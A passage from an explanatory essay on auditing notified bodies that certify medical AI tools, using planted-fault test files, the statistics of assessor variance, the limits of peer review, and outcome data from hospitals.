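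The rest reflects differences in the assessors' underlying detection rates. If *V* is the variance of those rates, the variance of the scores is 2.1 + (10 × 9 × *V*). Setting this equal to 6.3 gives *V* = 0.047, so the rates have a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points. *Some Theory on the Influence of the Inspector and Environmental Conditions* (1972) likewise argues that a factory inspector's habits affect every item they check, so inspectors' results differ by more than chance predicts.

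One file still can't show that the differences are lasting, because a tired reviewer could miss several faults in the same week. The coordinator should send a second file with different faults a few months later. An assessor who found four faults the first time should find about five the second time if the differences are lasting, or about seven if the low score was bad luck.

Missing faults also isn't quite the same as being lenient. To separate leniency from poor judgement, the file should include some features that look suspicious but meet the requirements. With ten of each, four assessors might score like this:

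| Assessor | Faults flagged | Sound features flagged | Likely explanation |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | Accurate |
| B | 9 | 6 | Too strict |
| C | 4 | 0 | Lenient |
| D | 5 | 5 | Little better than guessing |

An assessor could also find nine faults and approve the tool anyway, so the coordinator would need to record the verdicts too.

*Recommendations for quality assurance in digestion testing programs for Trichinella*, which covers tests for a parasite in meat, sensibly advises giving each food laboratory its own results and a summary that doesn't name the others. If a laboratory fails, the responsible authority approves its plan to correct the problem and checks that the laboratory carries it out.

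Publicly naming the notified bodies would put more pressure on them to improve and help hospitals decide which certificates to trust. But it would also help developers with weak products find lenient bodies. It therefore seems safer to give the names to the authorities first, and to publish them only if a lenient body has not improved by the next test.

### When assessors agree on the wrong answer

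Peer review can make assessors more consistent but less accurate. Suppose 10 of 20 assessors would approve an unsafe tool and the other 10 would refuse it. If the first 10 persuade the others during discussion, all 20 agree, but the number of false approvals doubles.

In experiments, review changes decisions more reliably than it improves them. In *(De)Noise* (2024), people made estimates in dollars and then revised them under one of five review procedures. All five procedures changed people's answers, but not all made them more accurate. Boudreau, in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, finds a similar pattern in experiments on scientific peer review. Reviewers there seem more reliable at filtering out weak work than at ranking strong work. This is mildly encouraging for notified bodies, since their job is closer to filtering.

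Even so, reviewers miss a lot. Experimental History's critical essay *The rise and fall of peer review* cites three studies in which reviewers caught only 25–30% of the major errors that researchers had planted in scientific papers. If assessors did as badly on a test file, most pairs would wrongly agree that a given fault wasn't there.

An organisation can also review its own work for years without improving it. At the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, lawyers checked a random 5–10% of judges' draft decisions for nearly 15 years. *Quality review of mass adjudication* analysed almost 600,000 cases and found that the checks had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or courts overturned the decisions. The board nevertheless reported that 94% of its 2018 decisions were accurate, a figure the researchers dispute in SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*.

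Test files with planted faults guard against this because the coordinator knows which faults the files contain. They work less well for loosely worded requirements, which have no agreed right answer. The best check on how assessors judge those requirements is whether the products they approve later harm people.

That check needs a lot of data. Ashwood and colleagues found that King County restaurants with a confirmed or probable link to an outbreak had averaged 18 points for critical violations, compared with 10 for the rest. But there were only 57 such cases, and the scores did not reliably predict which restaurants would have outbreaks. A cut-off low enough to catch half the outbreaks would also have flagged more than a third of the restaurants that had none.

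Chest-scan tools could provide much better data, because hospitals eventually learn about many of the tumours that a tool missed. A widely used tool could produce thousands of results to compare with its assessor's verdict. Somebody would have to collect these results from hospitals and link each one to the software version and the notified body that certified it.
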